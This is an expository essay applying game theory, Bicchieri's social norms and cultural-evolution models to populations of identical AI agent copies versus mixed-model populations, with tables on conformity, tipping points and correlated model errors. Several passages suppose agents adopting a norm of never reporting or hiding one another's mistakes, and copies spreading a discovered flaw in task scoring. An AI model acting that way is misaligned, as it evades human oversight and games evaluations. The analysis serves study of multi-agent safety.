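# Norms in populations of identical AI copies and in mixed populations

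## What a norm is and when agents count as copies

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. Firms now deploy agents in large numbers, and the agents in a group often run on the same model, since copying a model costs much less than training another. These agents meet in shared codebases, in markets and on message boards, where they need some way to settle who edits which file, whose turn it is, and what to do about a member that cheats. People settle much of this through norms, the informal rules of a group, which each member keeps partly because the others do. But people differ from one another, while agents may be copies. Few studies compare how societies of copies and societies of different models keep, enforce and break norms, and most of the evidence comes from copies alone.

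### The parts of an agent

A large language model (LLM) by itself only continues text. Engineers make it act by wrapping code around it, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, express as "agentic LLM = LLM + harness". The harness builds the prompts, calls the tools, tracks the job's progress, and runs the model through repeated cycles of reasoning, acting and observing without a human steering each step. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training fixes. The context changes from moment to moment and includes everything the agent has in view when it acts, such as instructions, memory, messages and files. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two agents with the same weights and the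 same context can therefore write different things, after which their contexts differ too.

According to *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), a model's weights may hold general knowledge and behavioural tendencies, while an agent's own past is mainly in its context and in external memory, a store outside the model that the agent can consult. Two agents on the same model therefore share these tendencies but may have different pasts. An agent is a *copy* of another when both run on the same weights, whatever their instructions and histories. A group is a single-model population if all its agents are copies running on one model, and a mixed-model population if they run on two or more.

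Copies can still be more or less alike. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that anyone who duplicates an agent has to choose whether to copy only the weights, the weights and the system prompt (the agent's standing instructions), or the whole conversation so far as well. Models that are not copies may still be closely related if they belong to one family, meaning they come from one developer and share much of their training.

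| What two agents share | Copies? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, instructions and history | Yes | One agent, forked in the middle of a job |
| Weights and instructions | Yes | Two support agents at one firm, each with its own customers |
| Weights only | Yes | A coding agent and a sales agent on one model |
| A model family | No | Agents on an older and a newer model from one developer |
| Neither weights nor family | No | Agents on models from two developers |

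Forked copies of an agent do not stay identical, because they start to receive different messages. How much the copies share matters when interpreting experiments. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists context, scaffolding (roughly, the harness) and the underlying model as the only things that distinguish one agent from another, and reports that agents matching on all three act very much alike. An experimenter who gives twenty copies the same prompt has held all three constant, so if the copies agree, the agreement might come from the weights or mostly from the prompt.

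### Conventions

Suppose A and B want to have dinner together, can't reach each other beforehand, and don't care which of two restaurants they end up in. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes to Luigi's** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game with two good outcomes. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither diner gains by switching alone. A and B cannot tell from the payoffs which one to pick.

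The philosopher David Lewis built the standard account of convention on games of this shape in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in a population's behaviour is a convention when five conditions hold and are common knowledge: everyone conforms to it; everyone expects the others to conform; everyone ranks the possible outcomes in roughly the same way; everyone prefers general conformity, provided at least all but one conform; and there is a rival regularity that everyone would have preferred on the same terms. Common knowledge means that everybody knows the conditions hold, knows that everybody knows it, and so on. The last condition makes conventions arbitrary: Americans drive on the right, but driving on the left would also have worked. Lewis later relaxed the account to allow for exceptions, and critics have attacked nearly every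 part of it, including the common knowledge requirement. The core has held up well enough to use here: a convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, which people follow because everyone else does.

### Norms

Following a convention requires no sacrifice once the others follow it, but many rules that groups care about are different because each member would do better by breaking them. The prisoner's dilemma is the usual model for such rules.

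| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Self cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Self defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Self does better by defecting, whatever Other does. If Other cooperates, Self gets 4 instead of 3, and if Other defects, Self gets 1 instead of 0. The same is true for Other, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated.

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, argues that social norms exist to deal with situations like this, where interests conflict but everyone could gain. She defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation), and that enough others expect them to follow it and are perhaps ready to punish or reward them (a normative expectation). The "ought" in normative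 expectations is one of obligation, whereas the "ought" of a traffic convention is mostly one of prudence. People who lose either belief no longer prefer to comply. How many others are "enough" varies from person to person.

A norm of cooperation changes what its followers want. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player most prefers to defect against a cooperator. Bicchieri's norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then cheating a cooperator, and last being cheated. This turns the dilemma into a coordination game with two stable outcomes, everyone cooperating or everyone defecting, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect. If the four outcomes are worth, for illustration, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and *p* is the chance that the other player cooperates, then cooperating is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and defecting is worth 2*p* + 3(1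 − *p*), or 3 − *p*. The follower cooperates when *p* is above one half and defects when it is below. A few observed defections can therefore make cooperation collapse by lowering *p*, even if the follower's character stays the same.

A norm is a behavioural rule that members of a population follow because they expect others to follow it and to think it should be followed. Unlike a convention, a norm can exist even when hardly anyone acts on it. Bicchieri's example is the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's account of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and leave them owing a favour. The norm of reciprocity explains why they worked at night, even though little reciprocity was seen among them.

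In practice, norms and conventions are hard to separate. Lewis argued that conventions tend to acquire an "ought" because people resent deviations that hurt everyone. Margaret Gilbert replied that this shows only a tendency, not an essential feature of conventions. Among agents, a shared way of naming files may start as a convention and become a norm once a stray name breaks another agent's work.

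### Regularities and operators' rules

People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter, and each expects the others to. Bicchieri observes that this is not a norm, because each would wear a coat whatever the others did. Shared behavior is much easier to mistake for a norm when the agents are copies. If a thousand agents running on the same model all decline to delete a colleague's files, their weights alone may explain it, without any agent's behavior depending on another's.

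Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, use three tests to tell norms from other regularities without looking inside the agents. The first is whether behaviour across the population becomes more uniform. The second is whether that uniformity vanishes when agents can no longer affect anything the others act as if they care about or, if it persists, whether such pressure once maintained it in that same community. The third is whether repeated runs from similar starting points settle on different behaviours. Animals that all drink at the only waterhole fail the second test, as do agents that have each separately learned the same best response. Traders racing to be fastest fail the third, because competition drives every market to the same limit. Anagnou and Salge leave for later work regularities that come from cognitive limits the agents share. A single-model population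 is an extreme case of something close to that, because its agents share all their weights.

An operator's rule, such as an instruction in a system prompt, also differs from a social norm in being more like a law. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, contrasts social norms with legal ones, which the state lays down explicitly, with named subjects, duties and penalties. Social norms have no clear author or date, and their sanctions are informal: gossip, ridicule, ostracism. Yet an agent may obey an operator's rule only conditionally. Bicchieri notes that "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a reasonable excuse under a social norm but not under a moral one. An agent that keeps its operator's rule while every other agent it can see breaks it is treating the rule as unconditional. If it drops the rule on seeing the others' conduct, the rule was working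 as a norm, whatever the operator intended.

### Sustaining, enforcing and escaping

Three questions about norms in a population are easy to confuse. The first is whether the population *sustains* a norm, meaning that its members keep complying over time. The second is whether it *enforces* the norm, meaning that members or the system penalize violations or make them impossible. Both a reprimand from another agent and a file permission that blocks a forbidden edit count as enforcement. The third is whether the population can *escape* a norm that serves it badly.

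A norm can survive where nobody will punish a breach, as when people leave tips at roadside diners they will never visit again. Where punishment does occur, it can stabilise almost any behaviour in a group, whatever else that behaviour does, according to a 1992 result of Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson cited by Anagnou and Salge. A stable norm may therefore be a bad one. Bicchieri describes norms that most members privately dislike but all obey, each assuming that the others obey out of conviction. Footbinding in China lasted because it was a condition of marriage, and a family that gave it up alone hurt its own daughters' chances of marrying. Agents might similarly settle into never reporting one another's mistakes. This would make cooperation smooth, and a population that was very good at sustaining norms would be very good at sustaining this one.

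### Hard cases

Two copies with different memories are still copies by the definition, but norms rest on expectations that come largely from experience, and experience is held in the context. One copy may have watched its peers keep a rule for weeks while the other watched them flout it, so the two could follow opposite norms even though they share every disposition in the weights. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) raises a related difficulty for counting all appearances of one character on one model as a single mind, since simultaneous instances of that character can hold contradictory beliefs.

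If one model is given ten roles, say a manager, a tester and eight programmers, the agents may behave differently, since instructions change behaviour. They are still a single-model population, and a flaw in the weights is present in all ten. One character running on two models is a mixed-model population, even though the agents appear to be the same.

A model trained on another's outputs, a procedure called distillation, is harder to classify. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* notes that distillation can pass on some of the teacher's knowledge and tendencies. The student is not a copy, because it has its own weights. If a different developer trained it, it is also outside the teacher's family, though it may resemble the teacher more than some family members do. The table grades models by where they came from, which is only a proxy for how they behave.

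A more radical worry is that copies are one individual many times over, and so not a group at all. Philosophers have not agreed on how to count them. *How to Count AIs* imagines a model that launches seventeen instances of itself and asks whether that makes one agent or seventeen. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports six ways of framing an AI self: by weights, instance, collective, lineage, character, or the whole system around the model. Defining copies by their weights leaves the question open and relies on something an operator can check.

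Copies of an AI can need conventions with each other even if they count as one individual. Andrei Marmor argued in 1996 that nobody can have a convention with themselves, because coordination problems arise from ignorance of what the other party does, and people are not ignorant of their own past. *Convention for One* (2026) responds with ordinary cases. In one, Kate takes a pill some time in the night but cannot remember by morning whether she did, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a signal to her later self. The reverse signal would have worked as well, so earlier and later Kate have a convention. Copies working in parallel are in a worse position than Kate, since neither sees the other's context unless something passes it across. Whether an agent might instead work out what its copy will do by consulting itself is a separate question, which bears on collusion. The argument extends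 less easily to norms. *Convention for One* grants that its examples contain little or no "ought", and a belief about what others think one should do requires that there be others.

### Whether language models follow norms at all

Bicchieri treats the expectations and preferences behind a norm as dispositions. People may never be aware of these dispositions, which become apparent when circumstances change, as when a habitual truth-teller discovers that everyone else lies. We can therefore look for such dispositions in a language model without deciding whether it has an inner life. Researchers disagree about whether experiments have found any.

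The dispute centres on a naming game. Software repeatedly paired 24 agents at random, and each picked a name from a pool of ten. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw only its own last five interactions. Populations reliably settled on a shared name, with no one in charge. Each population ran on a single model, so this evidence comes only from copies.

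In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) criticised the experiment on two grounds. The simulation code cut an agent's list of names down to the last one that had matched, which by itself makes agreement in later rounds more likely. More seriously, the models had probably read about such games in training and might be reproducing the known result. Barrie and Törnberg described the set-up to fourteen models, ten times each, and asked what it reminded them of. Most identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Fewer, though still many, could predict how the game would end.

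Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who designed the game, argue in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* that the recited strategy would keep the population from ever agreeing, because different pairs would lock in different names after their first success. They also asked models whether the rules described one opponent or a whole population, and every answer was one opponent, so the models were hardly applying what they had read about populations. Small committed minorities could also overturn an established name, and populations of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, sometimes abandoned their shared name for another unprompted, neither of which would happen if the models were reciting the textbook ending.

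The reply is right that recognising the game does not explain the path the populations took, but it leaves two problems unresolved. An agent that believes it has one partner holds no beliefs about a population, so Lewis's requirement of common knowledge is not met. Norms in Bicchieri's sense also involve following a rule that disadvantages the follower. Matching names is a coordination game, so success at it does not show whether models would do that.

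Anagnou and Salge take a position between the camps. The shared name counts as a norm by their three tests, though only weakly by the third, because populations lean towards particular names, and in later work large enough populations settled on the same word every time. But the experimenters set the stakes by awarding points, so the game cannot show what agents would treat as at stake without a score. A purchasing agent, for example, might have orders to "get a good deal" and a trained habit of being helpful to the seller. Anagnou and Salge are stricter about experiments in which a model abandons a correct answer after reading that several other participants gave a wrong one, because those participants are lines of text and cannot react. They call the result an emulated regularity, meaning that the model reproduces from people's writings a pattern that people once maintained through approval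 and reproach. A real norm could develop from it if agents could reward and sanction one another.

Anthropic reaches a similar view from experiments on its own Claude models. It judges that they inherited the content of the human history of norms and reputation, but not necessarily the disposition that history produced. This makes it especially important to watch what agents do. An agent may apologise for a breach, promise to change, and then commit the breach again. Anagnou and Salge argue that if harsher sanctions change only the apology, they do not affect anything the agent has at stake.

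## What cultural evolution predicts about variation and conformity

Cultural evolution is the study of how beliefs and practices spread through a population, persist and die out. Its models treat a practice somewhat as biology treats a gene, with learning in place of inheritance. Their predictions depend heavily on how much the members of a group differ from one another and how much groups differ. Nobody designed these models for AI agents, and the main experiment on tipping points used people. Neither the models nor the experiment compares identical copies with mixed populations, so any implications for copies have to be deduced.

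### Conformist transmission

If 60% of the adults in a village fish with nets and 40% with spears, and each child copies one adult picked at random, about 60% of the children will use nets. This unbiased copying leaves the frequencies roughly unchanged. Conformist transmission is a tendency to adopt the more common practice at a rate higher than its frequency, so that 60% in one generation becomes, say, 65% in the next. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* (2024) notes that this definition is stricter than the usual psychological sense of conformity. Someone who copies at random sides with a 60% majority 60% of the time, which looks like conformity but doesn't change the frequencies in the long run.

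Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the standard rule in 1985. Each learner observes three members of the population at random. If all three do the same thing, the learner does it too. If two do A and one does B, the learner adopts A with probability 2/3 + *D*/3, where *D* runs from 0 (unbiased copying) to 1 (always follow the majority). Let *p* be the share of the population doing A. The three observed members all do A with probability *p*³, exactly two do with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and exactly one does with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Multiplying each of these by the learner's chance of adopting A, and adding up, gives the share in the next generation:

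*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

*Weak individual preferences stabilize culture* (Acerbi and de Courson, 2025) gives the change in *p* as the product of the strength of conformity, *D*, the variation in the population, *p*(1 − *p*), and the majority's margin, 2*p* − 1. If any of these is zero, *p* doesn't change. If *p* starts at 0.6 and *D* = 1, the first step raises *p* by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.048.

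| Generation | Start at 0.6, *D* = 1 | Start at 0.4, *D* = 1 | Start at 0.6, *D* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.624 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 | 0.653 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 | 0.688 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 | 0.728 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 | 0.773 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.821 |

Two populations that began 20 points apart end up with opposite practices. Weaker conformity only slows this divergence. In each population, the practice that was more common at the start prevails, regardless of its merits.

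Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, used the rule to explain why neighbouring peoples stay different even though they mix and intermarry. Suppose everyone in one group does A, everyone in the other does B, and 5% of each group moves to the other every generation. Under unbiased copying, the difference between the groups shrinks by a tenth each generation until it disappears. With *D* = 1, most learners follow the local majority, and the groups settle at about 94% and 6% doing A.

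The result extends to more than two options. Denton, Liberman and Feldman (2022), in *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity*, proved that under pure conformity the option that starts out most common spreads to everyone, even if well under half the population held it at first. The outcome is less predictable for practices that lie on a scale, such as how much of one's time to give to a shared task. Heinrich Mora, Denton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity to continuous and discrete ordinal traits*, found that conformity can preserve variation in such practices over many generations. *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour* casts doubt on how much conformity explains. It concludes that conformity matters only marginally in coordination games and does not favour cooperation in a social dilemma, where a group most needs norms.

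### When everyone leans the same way

Learners in Boyd and Richerson's rule have no preference between A and B. Copies often will have one, because training gives them all the same bias, a leaning towards one option before they see what others chose. Acerbi and de Courson add such a leaning to the rule. In each generation a share α of those not doing A switch to it, whatever the others do:

*p*′ = *p* + *D* *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) + α(1 − *p*)

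With *D* = 1, the population stops changing either when everyone does A or when 2*p*² − *p* + α = 0, which has a solution only if α is at most 1/8. At α = 0.12 the solutions are 0.2 and 0.3. If A starts below 30%, it settles at 20%, and most members keep doing B although all of them lean towards A. If A starts above 30%, it spreads to everyone. At α = 0.13 there is no solution, and A spreads to everyone from any starting point. Its share grows by less than half a percentage point per generation around 25%, then speeds up. A change in preferences too small to notice can therefore make a long-standing norm collapse.

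The critical value is lower if conformity is weaker and higher if learners observe more than three others. Acerbi and de Courson gave every member the same preference to keep the model simple. This assumption is crude for people but fairly good for copies with similar instructions. In a mixed-model population, preferences might differ and partly cancel, so a convention that fits no model's preferences well could last longer than it would among copies.

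A shared bias also weakens the claim that conformity keeps traditions alive. *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors* (2024) starts from earlier findings that cognitive biases greatly reduce this effect, and predicts that groups stay different because they reinforce their norms.

### Punishment and selection between groups

A rule that nobody likes can last if the punishment for breaking it is heavy enough. Boyd and Richerson (1992) put this result in the title of their paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. In an invented example, each of 20 members loses 1 point by keeping a rule. If one member breaks it, the other 19 each fine the offender half a point, 9.5 points in all, so members do better by keeping the rule. A punisher loses a tenth of a point for each fine, but members fine anyone who refuses to punish as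 heavily as they fine a rule-breaker, so nobody gains by being the first to stop keeping the rule or punishing.

This arithmetic is the same whatever the rule requires, so a habit of never reporting mistakes would be as well protected as "test your code before you merge it". Henrich and Boyd's examples of what punishment can maintain range from wearing uncomfortable neckties to eating the brains of dead relatives.

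It is hard to get anyone to punish rule-breakers, because a member who keeps the rule but leaves punishing to others still enjoys the order without the burden of enforcing it. Henrich and Boyd (2001) recount the 1992 work's finding that when punishers gain more from punishing than they lose, they may multiply at first but never become more than a modest share of the group, because the others benefit from their efforts without punishing. Punishing the non-punishers solves the problem, provided that someone also punishes those who won't punish non-punishers, and so on. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI agents will punish one another at all when doing so leaves them worse off.

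Punishment can stabilise bad norms as well as good ones, but selection between groups may weed out the bad ones. A group with a better norm may grow faster, win its conflicts or attract imitators, and its norm then spreads. Richerson and colleagues (2003), following the geneticist George Price, hold that such selection requires heritable variation between groups. In Price's mathematics, the effect of selection depends on the covariance between a group's practice and its success, which is zero if every group has the same practice. If the agents in ten competing firms all hide one another's mistakes, some firms will still do better than others, but for other reasons, so competition between them won't remove the habit.

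Henrich and Boyd describe two peoples of southern Sudan, the Dinka and the Nuer, who before 1820 had the same technology and lived in similar country but organised themselves differently. Dinka tribes were no larger than a wet-season camp, while the Nuer kinship system could organise far more people over a wider area. The Nuer then conquered and settled Dinka land. After more than a century, many Dinka had adopted Nuer practices, and no Nuer had become Dinka. Henrich and Boyd use the case to argue that environment does not explain culture. It also looks like selection between groups, which was possible because the two peoples differed in how they organised themselves.

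Separate groups of copies may not differ in this way. Anagnou and Salge noted that in later runs of the naming game, large enough populations of one model settled on the same word every time. So splitting a thousand copies into ten isolated teams may not produce ten different norms to choose from.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled how one person's act sets off another's. He defined a person's threshold as the number or share of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. His main example was a riot, but the model applies to breaking any rule.

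In a group of 100, each member has a threshold, the number of violations they must see before breaking the rule themselves. If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the member with threshold 0 breaks the rule unprompted, the member with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 join in. If the threshold of 1 is changed to 2, the first member still breaks the rule, but no one else joins in because no one will act after seeing only one violation. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker, though the two are almost identical.

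If all 100 agents have a threshold of 50, meaning each violates the norm once 50 others have, nobody goes first. Forty-nine violators, whether intruders or agents with corrupted instructions, have no effect on the rest, but a fiftieth leads all the others to join.

Real copies would not have exactly equal thresholds, because their instructions and histories differ. Granovetter's equation shows how much this matters. The share violating in the next round equals the share of members whose thresholds are at or below the share violating now. Suppose some members are committed violators, and the others' thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 50:

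| Standard deviation of the others' thresholds | Committed violators, out of 100, who tip the rest |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 5 | 39 |
| 10 | 31 |
| 20 | 17 |

A group is easier to tip when its members' thresholds vary more, because the most willing members bring in the slightly less willing. Granovetter found a similar jump with no committed violators. In a crowd of 100 with a mean threshold of 25, about six people riot when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, and nearly everyone does when it is just above.

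Variation can also limit a cascade. Suppose half the members of a mixed-model population run on a model with a threshold of 10 and half on a model with a threshold of 90, so the mean is still 50. Ten violators on the first model draw in the rest of its copies, and the cascade stops at 50 violators. If all the copies had a threshold of 50, ten violators would draw in no one else, but fifty would draw in everyone.

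If a group stays quiet in one run, that is weak evidence that it will stay quiet in the next. Granovetter imagined drawing crowds of 100 at random from a city where people's thresholds for joining a riot are spread evenly from 0 to 99% of the crowd. About 37% of the crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of zero. Another 14% would contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. So just over half the crowds would end with one rioter or none, though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city's distribution exactly.

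### A tipping point among people

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, looked for a tipping point in groups of people. They recruited 194 people online and assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. Each group played a naming game much like the one described earlier for language models, except that players named a pictured face and played for money. Players didn't know how large their group was. Every group soon agreed on a name. The experimenters then added a committed minority of confederates who kept proposing a new name whatever the others did.

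Each of the five trials paired a group whose minority was below 25% with one of the same size whose minority was at least 25%. In the groups with the smaller minorities, an average of 6% of the ordinary members were using the new name at the end. Minorities of 25 to 27% won over between 72% and 100% of the ordinary members, and a minority of 31% won over all of them. In one trial, the minority that succeeded had just one more confederate than the one that failed.

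A quarter of a group can get the rest to switch to a new name even when each player wants only to match the next partner. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted, players choose the name that would have paid best over their last dozen or so meetings, which is the one most partners used. If 15% of the group is committed to the new name, the chance that a player meets it in most of twelve meetings is about 1 in 1,500. With 25% committed, the chance is about 1 in 70. Each player who switches, even briefly, makes others more likely to switch. For large populations, the model's tipping point is 24.3%.

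The simulated players in that model are identical, and each switches once the new name has a majority in its memory. If each could see the whole group, none would switch until half of it had changed. They tip at a quarter because chance gives them different histories. AI copies with separate contexts are similar in that they share weights but have different histories, which is a reason to doubt that shared weights make a population's norms hard to change.

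The experiment had only ten groups, and Centola and colleagues say that a 25% tipping point should not be expected everywhere. In their model, the tipping point rises with memory length but stays well below 50%. An AI agent's operator controls how much it remembers. Researchers have since measured tipping points directly in language models.

### The "rare but total" argument

These models suggest an argument about how norms change among copies:

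1. A norm changes when some members try a variant and the others take it up.
2. Copies of one model produce fewer variants than different models do.
3. So norms in a single-model population change rarely.
4. A variant that appeals to one copy appeals to all of them.
5. So when a norm does change, it changes for everyone.

A norm can also change without any agent trying a variant. An operator can rewrite every agent's instructions overnight or move all the agents to a new model. An estimate of how long a norm will last will therefore be too high if it counts only the agents' own deviations.

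Copies of one model probably produce fewer kinds of variants than a mixed population, but they still deviate from one another constantly because their output is partly random. If a copy tries something unusual in one decision out of a hundred, a thousand copies making a hundred decisions a day will do so a thousand times daily. However, some moves are so improbable for a given model that none of its copies will ever try them, while another model might try them in the first hour.

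Whether copies deviate together matters more for reaching a critical mass than how often each one deviates. If each of a hundred copies independently deviates one time in a hundred, there is practically no chance that 25 will deviate at once. But a misleading file that all hundred read could easily cause that many to deviate together.

Change is rare partly because the members conform, not only because they are alike. At *D* = 1, a variant with 2% support falls to about 0.1% in one generation, whatever model the members run on. A mixed-model population that conformed as strongly would be just as hard to change. The threshold model gives more support to the claim that similarity makes change rare, since at the same mean threshold, a population with less spread takes more violators to tip. But that difference shrinks quickly once copies have different contexts, and two populations may not have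 the same mean.

The most doubtful step in the argument is the one from a single copy to all copies. If one copy adopted a variant through a chance draw, or because of something unusual in its own context, its choice is weak evidence about the others. A sales agent's shortcut, for example, may be of no use to a coding agent on the same weights. If the variant's appeal does come from the weights, it is unclear why all the copies weren't using it already. A strong shared bias should show up when the norm first forms and leave little to change later. The likeliest exceptions, and the cases where the argument is strongest, are things that are hard to find but attractive once seen, such as a flaw in the way a task is scored. Once one copy finds the flaw and tells the others, they all have the same reason to use it.

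Varied populations can also change completely. Granovetter's most varied crowd, with thresholds from 0 to 99, did so, as did some of Centola's human groups. But copies may lack a partial stopping point like the one the two-model population reached at 50.

All these models also leave out how new members arrive. Human newcomers mostly learn a group's ways after joining it. *Migration, acculturation, and the maintenance of between-group cultural variation* (2018) assumes that migrants do this by conformist learning, but notes that no one had studied how individual migrants actually change. A new AI copy arrives with its dispositions already in place, so turnover strengthens a norm that those dispositions favour and weakens one that they don't. Suppose that members follow Boyd and Richerson's rule with *D* = 1, everyone does B, and in each generation new copies that start out doing A replace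 a fixed share of the population. If that share exceeds one ninth, B dies out, however long it has been the norm. Operators restart agents all the time, often with an empty memory, so a norm that conflicts with the copies' dispositions will probably last only if someone writes it into the text each new copy reads first.

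## How alike copies behave and how often their errors coincide

In models of cultural evolution, a norm's prospects depend on how much the members of a group differ, and researchers have begun to measure this for AI agents. Anthropic ran groups of its Claude agents and repeatedly found them making the same choices. In one trial, 30 agents on the same model started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate line of work in shared code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic told each member of a swarm to create something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can translate its own source code. Although the agents could talk to one another, those with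 similar projects still ran into similar failures.

A duplicate branch name is only a nuisance, but identical plans do more harm when agents compete for a scarce resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

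All these groups were made up of copies, with no mixed-model or human group for comparison. The agents also had nearly the same prompts, so their shared weights may explain only part of why they behaved alike. The incentives probably explain part of the high volume of requests, since people trying to buy concert tickets also keep reloading the page. Anthropic expects agents in real deployments to vary more, because their contexts will differ and they won't all be Claude models.

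Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, directly compared copies of the same model with different models. They asked 16 language models and 301 people twelve open questions, such as "name any city in the world". Some only had to give a valid answer, some earned a reward for giving the same answer as an unseen partner, and some earned a reward for giving a different answer. The table shows the share of pairs that gave the same answer.

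| Pair | No reward for either | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |

The models all received the same prompts, so the gap between 58% and 36% comes from sharing weights. The gap between 36% and 14% comes from whatever language models have in common that people don't. Giving the models personas with different ages, jobs and education made their answers more varied, but not as varied as people's. The 2025 models answered single questions with no prior history, so the figures probably overstate how alike two agents would be after weeks of separate work.

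### Shared mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a question wrong. They used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
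| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, the agreement rate was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. Models of similar size also agreed more. So did more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for company and architecture. If this continues, models from different developers will become more alike in their mistakes as they improve. The questions themselves could explain some of this agreement, because a very accurate model mostly fails on questions with a tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, and other accurate models will fail on those too.

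Kim and colleagues compared different models, not copies of one model. But two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the companies had disclosed no connection between them. An operator who buys models from two companies could therefore end up with something very close to a single-model population.

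Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 models rated résumés and each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same people and 75% of applicants would get no interviews. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would get none. When each firm picked a model at random from the pool, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were necessarily errors.

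Different models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now superseded, 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each error was the model's probability of a yes minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, or 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. All three models also overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the bias.

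The correlation of 0.77 is hard to interpret, though. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because only the outcomes would vary. Some of the correlation must therefore reflect events that nobody could have foreseen. Such events probably don't explain all of it, since the site's human crowd was much more accurate on the same questions, although the crowd, unlike the models, could follow the news.

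### The effective number of agents

People often have several agents vote on an answer or average their estimates, in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Suppose each of *N* agents makes errors with variance *σ*², and the errors of any two agents have correlation *r*. The variance of their average is *σ*²(1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)/*N*. If the agents were independent, it would be *σ*² divided by their number. The number of independent agents that would do equally well is therefore

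*N*ₑ = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

The statistician Leslie Kish published this correction in 1965 for surveys whose respondents resemble one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) apply it to teams of agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. For 100 agents, it gives 100/10.9, or about 9.2 independent agents, when *r* = 0.1, and 100/60.4, or about 1.7, when *r* = 0.6. The effective number never exceeds 1/*r*, however many agents join.

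| Agents | Effective number at *r* = 0.1 | Effective number at *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.67 |
| No limit | 10 | 1.67 |

The 60% that Kim and colleagues found on Helm counts only cases where both models were wrong. It is not an *r* of 0.6, because *r* also depends on how often the models are wrong together. Spiro's 0.77 can be used in the formula, and it makes the three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Three people with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 would be worth between 1.9 and 2.5.

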